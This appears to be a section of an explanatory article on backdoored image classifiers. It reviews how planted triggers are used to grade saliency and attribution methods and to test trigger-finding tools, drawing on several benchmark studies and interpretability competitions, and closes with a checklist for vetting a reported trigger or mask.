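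### Using a planted trigger to grade explanations

For most photographs, nobody knows which pixels a classifier used, so there is no correct answer to compare an explanation against. A planted trigger provides one, because the explanation of a stamped image should highlight the trigger.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, graded seven attribution methods this way. They planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet models with three different architectures. Half had a grey square of 20, 40 or 60 pixels a side as the trigger and one target class, and the other half had eight target classes, each with a trigger of a different colour, shape or texture. Some triggers were always in the bottom right corner and others moved around. For 100 stamped images per model, they computed a saliency map, ran an edge detector on it, and drew the smallest box around all the edges. They graded the box with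 three measures:

- **Overlap.** The intersection over union of the box and a box around the trigger.
- **Restored predictions.** They put the original pixels back inside the box and counted how often the model then gave the correct class.
- **Remaining difference.** The share of pixels that still differ from the original image after this.

These are averages over all 36 models, calculated from each model's published results. The first four methods use gradients. Occlusion slides a covering window over the image, and feature ablation covers fixed groups of pixels. LIME covers random combinations of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

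| Method | Overlap | Restored predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 76% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 64% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 70% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 72% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 77% |
| LIME | 0.39 | 89% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME finds whole triggers. It restores the most predictions but has the second lowest overlap. These measures can disagree because only overlap penalises a box that is too large. A box around the entire image would restore the original photograph exactly, so predictions would be as good as on clean images, but its overlap with the trigger would be close to zero. LIME's boxes evidently tend to contain the trigger and a good deal of the surrounding image. This is fine for removing a trigger but less useful for showing what it looks like. LIME also did worse on larger triggers. In the models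 with one target class, it restored 94 per cent of predictions for the smallest squares and 67 per cent for the largest.

Restoration sometimes failed even when the box covered almost all of the trigger. In one AlexNet model, the few trigger pixels left outside the box still produced the target class. A failed restoration therefore does not prove that the explanation highlighted the wrong region.

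Lin and colleagues also cite work by Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showing that people can train models to produce misleading saliency maps.

### A stricter benchmark

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, argue that most tests of explanations, including this one, are flawed. They propose that a test should leave the model unchanged, keep the altered images similar to the training images, have a known right answer, and produce a score that responds to small differences between explanations.

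Common tests fail at least one of these requirements. Many researchers delete the pixels that an explanation marks as important and measure how far the score falls, but this produces unnatural images, the same problem that the choice of fill causes for masks. Others retrain the model on such images, but then they are no longer testing the original model. Scoring an explanation by whether it falls on the labelled object assumes that the model relied on that object. Yang and colleagues agree with Lin and colleagues that a backdoor provides a better known answer to check explanations against. However, they object that Lin and colleagues' design does not ensure that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction, and that the overlap of two regions is too crude a measure. They rate their own benchmark, BackX, at 3.5 out of 4 and no other above 3, though they also wrote the requirements.

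In BackX, the triggers are half-transparent watermarks or faint patterns that differ from image to image. The benchmark takes the most important pixels according to an explanation, say the top 5 per cent, and replaces them with the pixels of the clean image. With $x$ for the clean image, $\tilde{x}$ for the stamped one and $\hat{x}$ for the partly restored one, the share of the trigger's effect on the target class $t$ that remains is

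$$\frac{f_t(\hat{x}) - f_t(x)}{f_t(\tilde{x}) - f_t(x)}$$

where $f_t$ is the score for the target class. If that score is 2 for the clean image, 12 for the stamped image and 4 after the restoration, the result is 2/10, so 80 per cent of the effect is gone. A similar fraction measures how much of the true class's score has come back. Both are necessary because an explanation could pick out pixels whose replacement disturbs the target class, as an adversarial pattern might, without bringing back the right answer. The benchmark also records how much of the trigger the selected pixels cover.

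Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on models for CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. Methods that use the gradient at the input, or average it along a path as integrated gradients does, mostly located triggers better than Grad-CAM and similar methods, whose maps are coarse. Two methods that average gradients over altered copies of the image located triggers best. All nine were better at lowering the target class than at restoring the true one. To the researchers' surprise, more visible triggers were not easier to locate. They suggest that an obvious trigger is easy to learn, so training makes fewer fine adjustments to the weights to respond to it.

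The ranking also depended on settings that papers often leave unstated. Plain gradients did better when Yang and colleagues ignored the sign of each pixel's attribution. Grad-CAM did better when applied to the model's probabilities, and integrated gradients did better when applied to the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Someone who uses the wrong setting may therefore blame the method for a poor map.

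The two benchmarks cannot settle which method is best, because neither BackX nor Lin and colleagues tested the learned masks described earlier in this article. BackX leaves them out, along with LIME and occlusion, as unreliable and slow. The closest test of such masks is Cognitive Distillation's use of mask size to pick out stamped images, which does not require the mask to be in the right place.

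### Finding a trigger that nobody has pointed out

All of these grades come from images that already contain the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, consider this a serious limit because a user who has such an image could often find the problem by looking at the model's mistakes. They compared attribution methods with synthesis methods, which build an image from scratch to produce a chosen output. Trigger inversion is a synthesis method.

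Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a single ImageNet model. Four were patches, such as a smiley face or a strawberry. Four were styles, such as a whole photograph redrawn in the texture of jellybeans. The last four were ordinary objects; for example, a fork in a photograph was meant to make the model label it "cicada". The patches and styles had success rates of 82 to 100 per cent, but the objects only 31 to 43 per cent. Because they planted the fork trigger on purpose, it is not a natural trigger in the sense used here, though a fork is a natural object.

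The attribution methods had the easier task. Casper and colleagues gave 16 of them images with a patch and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's true position. They compared the results with those of a plain edge detector, which doesn't use the model. Only occlusion beat it consistently. Five other methods, including LIME, were modestly better on average, and the rest were no better. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, had found occlusion poor at locating large triggers in random positions. Occlusion's results depend on its window size and step length, which may explain the disagreement, as may the different scoring methods.

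The researchers tested nine synthesis methods, including TABOR, adversarial patches and several ways of visualising what a neuron responds to. They gave each method the target class but no image containing the trigger. Each method produced 100 pictures per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best. Participants then had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw the pictures from each method, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine, for a total of 1,000 participants.

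No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The best ones used an image generator to make patches, or searched a large collection of photographs for real patches with a similar effect inside the network. TABOR was among the worst, apparently because it could not handle a patch of 64 × 64 pixels with recognisable content. Casper and colleagues had reproduced its original results on triggers of a few pixels before adjusting it for their own triggers. Showing people the pictures from all the methods together gave the highest score, though the advantage was too small to rule out chance. Nobody could reliably identify the styles with any method.

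Even these figures may be optimistic, because a real defender does not get eight options to choose from and usually has to find the target class first. Casper and colleagues also point out that models learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. The test also used only 12 triggers in one model, and a different set could change the ranking of the methods.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a competition based on this test. One task was to beat the best earlier score of 49 per cent, and a team led by Jieun Yun did so by improving the image generator. The other was to name four secret triggers in the same model, all ordinary objects. There were five entries, and competitors could use any method.

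| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun's team) | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Some of the wrong guesses probably describe what the model normally associates with the target class. The guess for the potted plant was "boxing gloves", and its target class was "punching bag". The guess for the carrot was "barrel", and its target class was "drum". The search had found features of the target class instead of the backdoor, which is also how natural triggers cause false alarms.

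Both entries that found all four triggers compared the backdoored model with a clean one. TextCAVs measures how strongly a class responds to a concept, given as a word, and ranks the words by the difference between the two models. This filters out concepts such as boxing gloves, which matter to "punching bag" in both models. RFLA-Gen2 looks for classes that only the backdoored model confuses. A clean ImageNet model is easy to download, but someone who buys an unusual model may have nothing to compare it with. FEUD found three triggers without using a clean model. It runs a search much like trigger inversion, with a penalty for resembling the target class, then describes the result in words and has an image generator redraw it. The redrawn picture is much easier to recognise, but the generator can turn an unclear pattern into a convincing picture of the wrong object, so one should test the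 new picture on the model again.

The competitors' methods also failed on styles. Later contests have used other kinds of data. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition to identify the triggers hidden in models that forecast several time series at once. Competitors in earlier contests mostly had to detect or remove backdoors, which is possible without knowing what the trigger looks like.

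Explanations have the same difficulty with accidental shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on data with artificial cues that correlated with a class, and made sure that the models relied on them. They tested attribution maps, methods that measure a model's response to a concept, and methods that list the most influential training examples. None was effective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a cue when it did not. If a mask covers a suspicious corner, a further test is therefore needed to show whether the model relies on that corner. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a common way to score different kinds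 of explanation on this task and concludes that some may detect unknown cues.

### A checklist for a reported trigger or mask

- Measure success on images that the search did not use, and leave out images of the target class.
- Run the same search for the other classes, and on a clean model if one is available. A high success rate means little if every search reaches it.
- Repeat the search from different starting points. If several unlike patterns work, do not assume that any of them is the attacker's.
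- After a repair, search again from scratch instead of testing only the trigger used for the repair. Check whether training on clean images alone would have done as much.
- For a mask, change the marked region and run the model again. When explaining a suspected trigger, see whether the correct class returns, not just whether the suspicious one disappears.
- Compare the mask with a region of the same size elsewhere and with the output of an edge detector.
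- Before trusting a published score, find out whether the method received an image with the trigger, the target class or a clean model.
- Show the result to someone who does not know the expected answer and ask what it depicts.
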